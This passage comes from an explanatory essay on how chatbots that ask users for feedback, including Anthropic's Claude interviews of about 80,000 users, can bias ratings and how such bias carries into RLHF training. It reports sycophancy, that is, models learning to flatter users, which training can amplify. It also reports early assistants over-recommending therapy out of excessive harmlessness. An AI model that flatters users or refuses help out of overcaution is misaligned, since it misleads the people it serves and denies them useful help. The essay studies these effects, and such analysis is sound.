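An interviewer's questions can change someone's opinion without distorting it. A user who gives a chatbot four stars, is asked what went wrong, remembers that it invented a quotation and lowers the rating to three has probably judged it more accurately the second time. Austin and colleagues point out that researchers have no clear way to decide which answer is the "true" attitude. Comparing ratings given with and without an interview can therefore be misleading. If one version of a chatbot asks for reasons before the rating and another asks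 afterwards, the ratings may differ even if the two versions are equally good.

### Stacked questions and lost answers

An interviewer can also change the results by failing to collect part of an answer. In the study with 15 students, the AI was instructed to ask one question at a time, but it asked two or more in 66 of the 230 turns that contained a question. Students frequently answered only the first.

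The same thing happened on a larger scale in the immigration and tariff interviews. The AI broke its instructions in about half of them, and more than 95% of those violations were double questions. Only a little over 60% of respondents answered both parts. More serious faults were rare. A language model that checked the transcripts flagged the AI for correcting people in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back against their views in about 5%. On closer reading, many of the supposed cases of pushback were harmless requests for examples.

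When a chatbot asks two questions at once, their order could bias the feedback. If it asks, "What worked well, and is there anything you'd change?", a user who answers only the first part gives praise but no criticism. Reversing the order would lose the praise instead. If the model habitually puts the positive part first, the same bias would recur across thousands of conversations.

The AI that interviewed the students also rarely asked for more detail. Of its 428 turns, 116 just acknowledged an answer, and the researchers coded 21 as probes. Some of the double questions may also have contained probes, so the true number could be higher. Several students noticed the stock phrases, and one said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers".

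Five of the 15 also felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. Zhang and colleagues argue that both effects come from the absence of a human listener, which gives people less reason to hide things and less reason to put effort into an answer. On this view, removing the human interviewer replaces one set of social pressures with another rather than making the interview neutral.

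That argument is plausible, but a study of 15 students, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, cannot establish it. The students' answers to the AI were about as long as their later answers to a researcher, but the two conversations had different topics and purposes. Technical problems may also have discouraged the students. The AI interrupted some of them, left others in silence so long that they wondered whether it was still running, and ended one session while the student was still engaged.

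The study describes its figures as a snapshot of one version of one model. A newer model may well keep to one question at a time, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that a plain instruction was not enough to stop this one from asking more than one.

### Seeming human

Chatbots that collect product reviews make it easier to study the effect of the interviewer's manner, because they ask about something other than themselves. In an online field experiment with 438 people, Goeken, Tsekouras and colleagues (*The Rise of Robo-Reviews*, 2020) found that collecting reviews through a chatbot made the ratings more favourable, especially when the product or service was objectively poor.

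Goeken and colleagues attribute this to audience tuning, or adjusting what we say to suit the listener. Only dissatisfied customers would need to change their answers much to do this.

If people inflate low ratings more than high ones when a chatbot asks, bad products would be harder to tell from good ones. Suppose people privately rate one product 4.5 and another 2.5, but add 0.1 to the first rating and 0.6 to the second when a chatbot asks. The recorded ratings would be 4.6 and 3.1, and the gap would shrink from 2.0 points to 1.5. This matters to AI developers because their systems' poor answers are usually the ones most worth finding.

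This result need not conflict with the Bangalore experiment, where the interviewer's claim won her clip fewer votes when it was visibly worse. Those men had to pick one of two clips, so pleasing her meant choosing the worse one. A reviewer can be kind with a smaller concession, such as raising a rating from two to three.

Three members of the same team published a fuller study of this "robo bias" in 2024. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2024), people watched a short film and reviewed it either on a standard form or through a chatbot that was moderately or very humanlike. In a field experiment, students evaluated a university course through a chatbot or a form. Ratings were higher with the chatbots, although the school's account does not include the size of the difference.

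The researchers found two reasons for the higher ratings. People enjoyed talking to a moderately humanlike chatbot, and that enjoyment raised their ratings. A very humanlike chatbot raised ratings further because people felt that someone was with them. Heimbach (2024), in *Retailers, Reviews, and… Robots?*, compares this with people's reluctance to give negative feedback face to face.

Only the second reason resembles politeness. The first is mood, and its effect is harder to interpret when a chatbot asks about itself. If people rate a film higher because they enjoyed chatting with a review bot, the increase is an error, since the chat has no bearing on the film's quality. But being enjoyable to chat with is part of what makes an assistant good, so a developer would want the assistant's rating to reflect that enjoyment without hiding faults in its work, such as a badly written letter.

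A working paper by the same team, also called *The Rise of Robo-Reviews*, reports four studies with 1,012 people. The higher ratings persisted whether the seller or a third party asked, so people were probably not just sparing the seller. This suggests that an interviewer can inflate answers without having a stake in them.

Reviews given to the chatbots were also shorter and less helpful than those on a form. But in the political experiment, people wrote more than twice as many words to the AI interviewers as they did in a text box, probably because those interviewers kept asking for more. People may write briefly in a chat window unless prompted to continue.

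A physical robot can change who answers a questionnaire. For *Impact of Table-Top Robots on Questionnaire Response Rates at a Science Museum* (2025), Natori, Iio and colleagues put a paper questionnaire near the last exhibit of a Japanese museum for 21 days. On some days, a small robot turned towards passing visitors, gestured and asked them to fill it in. On others, a cloth covered the robot and a loudspeaker made the same request. On the rest, there was no request.

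| | Robot | Loudspeaker | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors who filled in the questionnaire | 10.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Average length of written comments (characters per questionnaire) | 10.7 | 11.8 | 21.1 |

In a second experiment at the museum's exit, where the robot looked less like an exhibit, 3.2% responded to the robot and 1.2% to the loudspeaker. The robot seems to have drawn more responses than a voice alone, though this may be only because it was easier to notice.

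The content of the comments also changed. With no request, 74% of comments expressed a feeling about the visit, such as having had fun, and the rest suggested improvements. When the robot or the loudspeaker made the request, 86% expressed a feeling. That figure combines the two, so it doesn't show whether the robot made people more emotional than the loudspeaker did.

The simplest explanation is that a request brings in visitors who have nothing particular to complain about, while people who seek out a questionnaire unprompted often have a suggestion to make. Consistent with this, the robot collected about 1,100 characters of comments per 1,000 visitors, compared with about 740 when there was no request. It therefore probably added brief remarks from casual visitors rather than silencing the more critical ones.

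A chatbot that asks every user for feedback may also get more responses from people who have no complaints. The share of complaints would then fall even if their number stayed the same and nobody became more polite. This could make the feedback more representative, since people who volunteer it tend to have strong opinions. But a developer who saw the share fall after introducing the request might wrongly conclude that the product had improved.

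### One interviewer for the whole sample

When one model conducts every interview, no other interviewer's errors can offset its own. Claude conducted all of Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users. If ρ, the share of variation that comes from the interviewer, were 0.02, the design effect would be 1 + 80,507 × 0.02, or about 1,611, and the effective sample size would be about 50 (80,508 / 1,611). The margin of error for a yes-or-no question would then be about 14 percentage points, compared with about a third of a point under the usual calculation, which ignores the interviewer.

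Interviewing more people barely helps, because the effective sample can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Interviews by one interviewer | Effective sample if ρ = 0.02 | Effective sample if ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 909 |
| 80,508 | 50 | 988 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 999 |

The value of 0.02 comes from human interviewers and is only an illustration. The right figure for AI interviewers could be much lower or higher, and would depend on the question. The calculation also treats Claude as one interviewer drawn at random from many possible interviewers, such as other models or Claude with different instructions. It estimates how far Claude's results might be from the average that all those interviewers would get.

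Even with an effective sample of 50, the 80,000 or so interviews show the range of things people say, including problems that only 50 interviews would miss. They can also show that one group is more worried than another, provided the interviewer affects both groups equally.

The data alone would not reveal the shared error. An analyst could split the interviews at random into two halves of 40,254 and find that the results matched almost perfectly. This would show only that the same interviewer gets the same results twice, though it would look like proof of reliability.

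Using the same AI interviewer for everyone has a real benefit, as supporters of standardised surveys could argue, because differences between respondents can't then come from differences between interviewers. A human interviewer may be patient with one person and short with the next. A student who spoke English as a second language liked the fact that the AI never seemed confused. But an interviewer that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction can still bias the average.

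A web form can also contain an error that the whole sample shares, because everyone sees the same wording, but anyone can read the form and spot a leading question. An AI interviewer is harder to check this way because, although it may ask everyone the same opening question, its probes depend on what each person says. Austin and colleagues compared the words used in different interviews and judged them consistent, but similar vocabulary does not guarantee equal treatment, since "What did you like about it?" and "What did you dislike about it?" differ by only one word.

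Because the interviewer's follow-up questions vary, they may not bias everyone's answers in the same way. An interviewer that agrees with whatever people say might push both enthusiasts and critics toward more extreme answers. This could leave the average unchanged but make the two groups appear further apart than they are. An interviewer that welcomed praise and asked critics to justify themselves would raise the average instead. In both cases, comparing groups would no longer cancel out the interviewer's influence.

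Flexible interviewing does not always carry this risk. Barari and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which human interviewers who could depart from the script got better answers without significant interviewer effects. But that study could compare its interviewers with one another, which is impossible when a single AI conducts every interview.

A company that upgrades its chatbot also replaces every interviewer on the same day. *AI Conversational Interviewing* used instructions written for GPT-4o. When OpenAI released GPT-5, the team tried the same instructions with the new model and got worse interviews, with too many probes and a tendency to wander off the subject, so it kept the older model. If a chatbot asks users about its own work, an upgrade changes both the work and the way users are questioned about it, and a rise in ratings could come from either.

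## What happened when AI developers had an AI interview people about AI?

Anthropic has used Claude to interview more than 80,000 people about AI. Most spoke well of AI, though many also had serious complaints. The company doesn't appear to have asked similar people the same questions without Claude, so its results can't show how much the interviewer affected the answers.

Anthropic Interviewer is a version of Claude with instructions for conducting interviews. Other researchers have used language models to ask people about their values, usually on subjects other than the model itself.

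### Interviews with 1,250 professionals

For the first test, in late 2025, Anthropic recruited people through crowdworker platforms, websites that pay people to do small online jobs. A thousand came from the general workforce, 125 were scientists and 125 worked in creative fields such as writing and visual art. All had a main job other than crowdwork.

Researchers gave Claude their goals and their hypotheses about each group, and it drafted an interview plan for them to edit. Claude then interviewed each person on Claude.ai for 10 to 15 minutes and helped a researcher analyse the transcripts.

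The AI that drafted the questions had access to the hypotheses, so it could have created a demand effect by writing the expected answers into the questions. Human editing may have caught the obvious cases. But even the stated goal for the creative group, to learn how they "currently integrate AI into their creative processes", assumed that they used AI, so an illustrator who refuses to use it would have had to start by rejecting that premise.

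People still criticised AI freely. In the general workforce, 55% expressed anxiety about its effect on their future, and in 79% of the interviews with scientists, doubts about trust and reliability were the main obstacle to using it for research. One economist said the problem was AI "hallucinating, or to put it bluntly, lying". Most of these complaints were about AI in general, so few would have felt like criticism of the interviewer.

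### Did people describe their own use accurately?

Anthropic sorts uses of AI into augmentation, where a person and the AI work on a task together, and automation, where the AI does the task. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation. In Anthropic's records of how people actually used Claude, the share was only 47%. Anthropic offers five possible explanations:

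| Possible explanation | Could the interviewer have contributed? |
|---|---|
| The participants and the Claude users were different people | No |
| People rework Claude's output after the chat, so the records overstate automation | No |
| People use other companies' AI for other tasks | No |
| People's accounts of their habits differ from what they do | Yes, if they gave a different account because an AI asked |
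| People see their use as more collaborative than it looks in the records | Perhaps, if the questions encouraged that view |

Social desirability bias is a plausible cause. In the general workforce, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and "it helps me improve my reports" sounds better than "it writes my reports". But people might give the same answers on a paper form. An interviewer effect would be only the difference caused by having an AI ask the questions, and an AI interviewer could even reduce the bias if people admit more to a machine.

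The gap could also arise even if everyone answered accurately, because the 65% is a share of people and the 47% is a share of tasks. Suppose 100 people each use AI for ten tasks. Sixty-five of them collaborate with it on six tasks and hand over four, while the other 35 collaborate with it on two and hand over eight. Then 65% would say they mainly collaborate with AI, but only 46% of the tasks would be collaborative.

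### Who asked for the 97.6% satisfaction rating?

After the interview, Anthropic asked participants three fixed survey questions. On a scale from 1 to 7, 97.6% rated their satisfaction with the conversation at 5 or higher, and about half chose 7. About 99% said they would recommend the format.

So the rating came from a separate survey, not from a question in the interview. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say where the survey appeared. If it was on Claude.ai, the setting resembled the 1999 experiments in which people answered questions about a computer on that same computer. If it was on the crowdwork platform, the setting was more like having people answer on a different computer.

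Other factors could also explain the high ratings. Crowdworkers often depend on a client to approve their work, and people who gave up partway through may never have reached the survey. Participants may also have enjoyed the interview. They weren't this positive about everything, since only 65% of the general workforce were satisfied with AI's role in their work.

Whatever the cause, a score this high does little to help improve the interviewer. Only about 30 of the 1,250 people chose 4 or lower, so even a much better version could hardly score higher.

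### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

The much larger study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, came out in March 2026. For one week in December 2025, a pop-up invited Claude.ai users to talk to the interviewer, and the published results cover 80,508 people in 159 countries. Particle News reports that Anthropic had 112,846 responses before filtering. Anthropic says it excluded people who didn't answer the question about their concerns. If annoyed users were more likely to leave before answering it, the remaining group would look happier than everyone who started.

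Two participants have posted their conversations online, as *Interview with Claude* (2025) and *anthropic research subject #80,508*. Both interviews open with the same script. The interviewer says that it is from Anthropic, jokes "Yes, I'm an AI asking about AI", and explains that the answers will "help shape how we think about AI in everyday life". It then covers the same ground in the same order:

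1. What did you last use an AI chatbot for?
2. If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI help you with?
3. What larger hope lies behind that?
4. When has AI felt like a step towards that vision?
5. How might AI develop in ways that go against your vision or values?
6. Is there anything else we should know?

The fourth question is slanted. Anthropic reports that 81% of people said yes when asked, "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" But in both posted transcripts, the interviewer says "Can you tell me about a time", which assumes there was one, so someone with no such experience would have to correct the interviewer. This wording may have encouraged positive answers, though about 19% of people evidently still said that AI had fallen short or hadn't yet done what they wanted.

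The fifth question is about how AI might develop, not what has already gone wrong. In one posted interview, the interviewer then asked whether the participant had "seen or experienced anything like that already". In the other, the participant described lost work before any such follow-up. Across the study, unreliability was the most common concern, at 27%, and most people who discussed it at length had experienced it themselves.

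Asking people for a larger hope also changed the results. Anthropic says that many people began by talking about productivity, then turned to family or free time when the interviewer asked for the underlying reason. Those later answers may be what they cared about most. But someone who only wanted help with email still had to name a larger hope, and Claude assigned each person to a single category. If Claude had used their first answers, it would probably have put more people in the categories about work.

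### What two transcripts show about the interviewer

The interviewer, Claude, praised and paraphrased almost everything people said, much as the AI interviewers in earlier studies did. In *Interview with Claude*, a visual effects artist wanted an assistant to send reminders, update a calendar and buy groceries. Claude suggested, in its own words, that the deeper goal was to "free up mental bandwidth" and asked, "Does that sound right?" The summary was reasonable, and the artist said "Yeah".

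In the same interview, the artist described starting a job on a home computer while on a plane. The interviewer was careful to ask whether AI had been involved at all, rather than crediting it, and learned that Claude Code had found the right file. The interviewer then called this "a perfect example" and asked what made AI particularly good for the task, which invited more praise.

The artist was polite but blunt. They said they had lost so much paid work to AI tools that they were leaving the profession, and asked Anthropic's staff, "what work do you consider redundant?" They addressed the question to "you guys" at the company rather than to Claude, so they still had the people behind the interviewer in mind.

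*anthropic research subject #80,508* describes an interview in which the participant raised their most serious complaint only when the interviewer asked, at the end, whether there was anything else. During a stressful period, an AI chatbot had encouraged them to dwell on their insecurities, and they spent several days in a bad state. They had not mentioned this when the interviewer asked about their concerns.

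Some people treated the interviewer as the same Claude they used every day. One South Korean user, who had confided in Claude instead of a friend and lost the friend, told it, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." According to Anthropic, the interviewer could also draw on users' earlier conversations if they had turned on Claude's memory feature, so for them it was more like an acquaintance than a stranger. These examples show that people could criticise AI directly to Claude, but not how many chose not to.

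### Where the 67% positive rating came from

The best-known result is that 67% of people view AI positively. Claude, not the person interviewed, rated each person's attitude from 1 to 7 after reading the transcript, and Anthropic counted a 5 or higher as positive. One of Anthropic's charts gives the average for negative sentiment as 33%, which is everyone else, so the negative figure seems to include neutral people.

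Claude both asked the questions and rated the answers, so its errors in the two tasks could reinforce each other. If the interviewer keeps saying "that's a great example", the transcript sounds more enthusiastic than the respondent was, which could raise the ratings even if respondents said nothing more favorable. Anthropic could check for this by deleting the interviewer's lines from a sample of transcripts and having human coders, or another company's model, rate the respondents' answers.

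Anthropic acknowledges that active Claude users already find AI useful, and that asking about hopes before concerns may have led people to dwell on the positive. It also argues that the interview's structure can't explain all of the results. People who valued a particular benefit of AI were more likely to fear the related harm. For instance, those who valued its emotional support were three times as likely to worry about depending on it. Across five such pairs, the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 3. If the order of the questions had created these links, Anthropic would expect them to be about equally strong.

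This is a good defence of the finding that hope and fear often go together. It is a much weaker defence of the 67% figure, because an interviewer that made everyone sound slightly more cheerful could leave the differences between the pairs unchanged.

### The same subject on a questionnaire

During the same weeks, the polling company YouGov ran an online survey of Americans for Anthropic (2026). It might seem a natural check on the interviews, but almost everything about it was different:

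| | AI interviews | Public survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 80,508 Claude users worldwide | 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over, weighted to match the population |
| Who asked | Claude, in a chat | A web questionnaire |
| Hopes | Open question about what AI could do for the respondent | Choose three from a list of 17 |
| Fears | Open question, with answers sorted by Claude | Mark and rate worries from a list of 20 |
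| Share concerned about jobs | 22% (25% in North America) | 64% |

People reported fears far more often on a form than to Claude, but this may be partly because the public survey included people who don't use AI, who were more worried. Among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all.

That still leaves a large gap between 54% and the 25% of North Americans who raised the subject with Claude. Much of it probably comes from the survey's list of 20 possible harms, because someone may tick "job loss" on a list but not think of it when asked an open question. The survey also counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Politeness towards Claude could account for some of the remainder, but the data can't separate it from these other causes.

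The results for hopes show how much wording can matter. Among Americans, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes, while only 9% of the interviewed users mainly wanted AI to solve problems for society. The interviewer had asked what AI could do for *them*, and a healthy person might well answer with an everyday need, such as help with email, rather than a cure for disease.

### Critics and defenders

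In May 2026, three interview specialists criticised the larger study in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (Cotter, De and Kumar, 2026). They argue that a good interviewer draws on their own life and reflects on how it affects the conversation. For example, someone who grew up poor may find it easier to discuss debt with an interviewer from a similar background. Survey researchers would call this an interviewer effect and try to reduce it, while Cotter and colleagues see it as a way to reach a fuller understanding.

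They say that Claude has no such position because it has no body or life history. But respondents could still assign it one, since Claude had told them it was an AI from Anthropic, which gave it an obvious connection to the subject. Cotter and colleagues come close to this point when they warn that a system with no personal perspective can still reflect the views of the company behind it.

They also argue that an AI following fixed instructions can't really adapt to a conversation. The two transcripts partly support this, because the interviewer says "I'd actually like to go back to something you mentioned earlier" in both, which suggests the line was scripted. But each time, the interviewer returned to something specific and personal that the respondent had said, so it was adapting within its script.

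The critics' most practical complaint is that Anthropic didn't disclose the instructions or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the praise and paraphrasing was deliberate. Anthropic disclosed more about the first study, releasing the 1,250 transcripts so that anyone can look for leading questions.

The main defence of using an AI interviewer is scale. A reader who commented on the critics' article agreed with much of it but asked how human researchers could have conducted 80,000 interviews in so many languages. Kirchner, in *AI Use*, defends the sample more narrowly, saying that Claude users may be biased towards AI but know from experience what they're talking about. Both are good reasons to use the interviews to find out what kinds of things people say, but weaker reasons to trust the percentages.

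### Later studies

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) started a monthly survey about work, using the same interviewer. Anthropic invites a small random group of Claude users each month, so the results depend less on who notices a pop-up in a particular week. People still choose whether to accept, and the months are comparable only if the interviewer behaves the same way throughout.

The older interviews have also been useful for comparing groups. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the people who reported the largest speed gains were more worried about losing their jobs to AI. A general tendency to please Claude wouldn't easily produce that pattern.

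The next study, Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026), came closer to asking about Claude's own effects. It covered about 2,000 Claude users and combined questionnaires, AI interviews and usage records. According to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, 2,192 people took part in March and 624 of them answered again six months later.

The interviews and the questionnaires gave different impressions of how people's abilities had changed. Of the 535 people interviewed about their abilities, 80% described a skill they had gained or improved, and 15% described one that had declined. But on the questionnaire, overall sense of competence fell slightly over the six months, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Both results can be true, because many of the new skills depended on having AI at hand, and someone can learn to build an app while feeling less capable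 in general. Still, a developer who had only the interviews would have heard mostly about gains.

Claude also rated 80% of these participants as positive about AI. The increase from 67% doesn't show that users had become more positive, because the questions were different and the participants were active, paying users, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026).

The researchers adjusted for one source of bias, which is that some people give high scores to everything. People who used AI more deliberately reported greater wellbeing, but 虎嗅网 says some of these links weakened after this adjustment. The adjustment addresses differences between respondents, so it wouldn't remove a bias that Claude caused in all of them.

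### Do the interviews reach Claude's training?

Both posted interviews from December 2025 end with a promise to use the findings to "build Claude in a way that reflects what we've learned". The privacy policy for later interviews is more explicit, listing improving Anthropic's services and conducting research, "including model training", among the uses of people's responses. Under the policy, Anthropic may also combine answers with summaries of how people use Claude and share them with outside researchers or journalists.

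Anthropic has permission to train on the answers, but may not have done so. The answers may instead influence the staff who decide what to change. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the team turns its research into changes to Claude's behaviour, new tests and product improvements. If the answers reach Claude this way, staff can at least discount a suspiciously flattering result before it affects the model.

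The clearest published example of this kind of research influencing how models are trained is a study of conversations rather than interviews. Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, then added training data on relationship advice for two models. One of them, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) half as often as the previous version when giving such advice.

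### Other models that ask people what they value

Other researchers have used language models as interviewers to learn what people want a system to do. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 ask people about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 then used each conversation to predict how that person would judge new cases. These predictions were often better than ones based on instructions people had written or examples they had labelled.

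The model didn't ask about itself, so people had no reason to soften their answers to avoid offending it. It also wasn't trained on their answers, but only read them before making its predictions. Unlike the Anthropic interviews, the study could check those predictions against people's own judgements. But if an interview changes someone's mind, the model may predict their new opinion well without having learned the old one.

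In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman came closer to having a model ask about itself. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to difficult messages, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It helped each person work out what mattered to them and wrote this up as a short "values card" for them to approve. Participants then judged whether moving from one value to another would make someone wiser. Their judgements linked the cards into a "moral graph" showing which values people considered wiser.

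These questions were about how ChatGPT should behave, not how well it had done, so politeness was less of a risk than acquiescence. People had accepted mistaken categories from a survey chatbot, and a well-written card may be even harder to reject because it can express someone's values more impressively than they could. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, which could mean either that the cards were accurate or that people liked the way they were written. The study proposed the graph as a training target but didn't train a model on it.

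OpenAI funded that project through a 2023 grant programme for public input into AI. In 2025, it collected opinions itself, without an AI interviewer, by asking about 1,000 people to compare possible answers from its models and explain their choices. It then revised parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, so these opinions could influence later training.

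Anthropic had used a more direct method in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions, with no chatbot suggesting what they meant. The company then trained an experimental model on the result.

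## What does biased feedback do to a preference dataset and the model trained on it?

Overly kind feedback harms a model trained on it when people are kinder to some answers than to others, because training then favours whatever earned the extra kindness. If people are too kind to every answer by the same amount, the feedback does little harm. No published experiment appears to have traced this effect from a chatbot's own request for feedback to a finished model. The concern rests on fairly simple mathematics and on studies of other kinds of feedback, including several in which models learned to flatter.

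### Turning choices into scores

Many developers collect choices between pairs of answers, but a reward model has to give each answer a score. The usual link between the two is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modelling:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the rewards, or scores, of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters:

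| A's lead over B | Share of people who choose A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

Training a reward model reverses this process by estimating scores from choices. If 62% of people choose A, the best-fitting scores are about 0.5 apart. The choices don't show why people preferred A, and a single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and everything else that might have swayed them.

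### Which errors cancel out

If people like a chatbot and add the same bonus, c, to both of its answers, the gap between the two scores is (rA + c) − (rB + c), which is still rA − rB. People make the same choices, so the reward model learns the same thing.

Ratings of single answers lack this protection. If half of users would privately give an answer a thumbs-up, a bonus of 0.8 on the same scale raises that share to 69%. A manager comparing this month's ratings with last month's would mistake the increase for an improvement in the answers.

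The bias could still leave training unharmed if it raises all scores equally, because training depends on how an answer scores against others the model might have given to the same request. But if users rate more generously only when the chatbot ends by asking how it did, answers that ask will score higher and training will favour them.

A bonus for the warmer answer doesn't average out either. Suppose answer A is more accurate than answer B and deserves a lead of 0.5, so 62% of people would choose it on its merits. B is friendlier, and people add 0.8 to its score for that. A's lead becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and only 43% choose it. More comparisons would make the reward model more likely to score B higher. If people add the same bonus on every subject, a cold answer will lose to a warm one unless it is better by more than 0.8.

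A bonus of 0.8 is modest compared with the effect found in Bangalore. When the foreign researcher said the degraded video was hers, the odds that a rickshaw driver would choose it rose about thirteenfold, a bonus of about 2.6 on this scale. But she was there in person, and a chatbot's bonus may be far smaller.

Raters are sometimes right to favor the warmer answer. The kinder of two answers may be better for someone who has just lost a parent, and a developer would want the reward model to learn that. Higher ratings for warmth distort the data only when people wouldn't give them if asked privately, or if they knew what the friendlier answer got wrong.

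Compressed ratings do a quieter kind of damage. In the earlier example of two products reviewed through a chatbot, the better one still won, but the gap shrank from 2.0 stars to 1.5. If the random error in each rating stays the same, a developer needs about 1.8 times as many ratings to measure the difference equally well. (In the 1999 experiments, people who answered on the computer they were judging also varied less.)

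The shrunken gap matters more when a developer adds several rewards together. If the worse answer earns 1.7 extra points for being short and neatly formatted, it would still lose overall with a quality gap of 2.0, but it would win if the gap were 1.5.

Feedback is also biased when dissatisfied users respond less often than satisfied ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are pleased and 400 are not. If 10% of the pleased users and 2% of the others respond, the developer receives 60 good reports and 8 bad ones, so satisfaction looks like 88% instead of 60%. The shortage of bad reports is probably a bigger problem than the inflated average, because the developer has only 8 reports from which to learn what went wrong for 400 people. If the dissatisfied users who didn't respond had mostly received false information, the reward model will be trained on hardly any examples of falsehoods that users disliked.

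### How the form of a question reaches the model

An error in the data might still not carry over to the trained model. The clearest test of this did not involve chatbots. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The researchers gave everyone the same definitions but randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts.

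| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

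Kern and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on the labels from each layout, using an early language model called BERT, and tested every classifier on labels pooled from all five layouts. The classifiers trained on single-screen labels were the worst at recognising offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 77%, against 79% to 80% for the others. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

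Training removed some of the disagreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the hate speech labels from different layouts agreed at 0.48 to 0.60, while the classifiers' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement between labels was presumably random, since only three people labelled each tweet in each layout, and training averaged it out. Some of the remaining disagreement may be chance variation in training, but the differences in accuracy suggest that the layout also affected the classifiers.

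*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a similar problem in Anthropic's early chatbot work. Many of the models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had pushed too hard for harmlessness. They thought their data collection explained the result, because the models had never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like beyond the first turn of a conversation. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem.

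Some ratings may not reflect any opinion that a reward model could learn. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. They also looked for people who had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with an offer of help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When a rater has no view about a greeting, a friendly request for feedback could easily determine the score, though nobody has tested this.

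The less consistent raters were also more lenient about harm. This link may be partly arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out such raters would produce a better reward model.

They also answer the objection that a more elaborate statistical model could account for these errors, for instance by estimating each rater's habits separately. They agree that it could capture more of the pattern, but argue that it would still confuse a weak preference with no preference. Such a model also couldn't detect a bonus that every rater adds, because it compares raters with one another.

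In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants what to want, so that they could tell whether a change in answers came from the question and not from people's own preferences. In a simple driving game, participants lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared pairs of short routes.

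People can sensibly make that comparison either by counting the points each route has earned so far or by judging how far each falls short of the best possible driving. A route that stops to collect a coin might earn more points than another but fall further short of the best driving. The researchers steered people towards one method or the other by displaying the relevant figure, training them, or changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?"

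Showing people the figures and training them both clearly shifted their choices, while rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings. These shifts also changed the reward function learned from the choices. When people saw the figures, the learned reward more often produced near-perfect driving. Training people to judge the driving also helped, but training them to count points led to comparatively poor results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer these methods as ways to improve the data, but if a developer can deliberately steer people's answers without changing what those people want, a chatbot could also do so accidentally.

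Survey researchers D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is partly survey research, because it elicits, filters and combines people's judgements. They find that current practice is weak by survey research standards at defining whose opinions it collects and what exactly it measures. They concentrate on how developers choose and instruct raters, but who asks the question should be considered too. Frauke Kreuter also worked on the tweet experiment and on the study that checked graduates' answers against university records.

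AI interviewers are good at collecting people's stated wishes, but those wishes are harder to use than they look. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset that records both what people say they want from AI and how they rate its answers. It reports that people's priorities matched the qualities they perceived in the answers, but on average had almost no relation to the text features meant to represent those qualities. Requests about length were more informative. Even a sincere statement that someone values honesty may therefore give the developer little to train on.

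### How training enlarges a small bias

A reward model only scores answers. The larger change comes when a developer trains the chatbot to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step, in which training changes the probability of each possible answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β (beta) is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user, and these score 0.8 higher than plain answers only because of the flattery. If β is 2, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^1.6, or about 5, so flattering answers rise from 10% to about 36% of the total.

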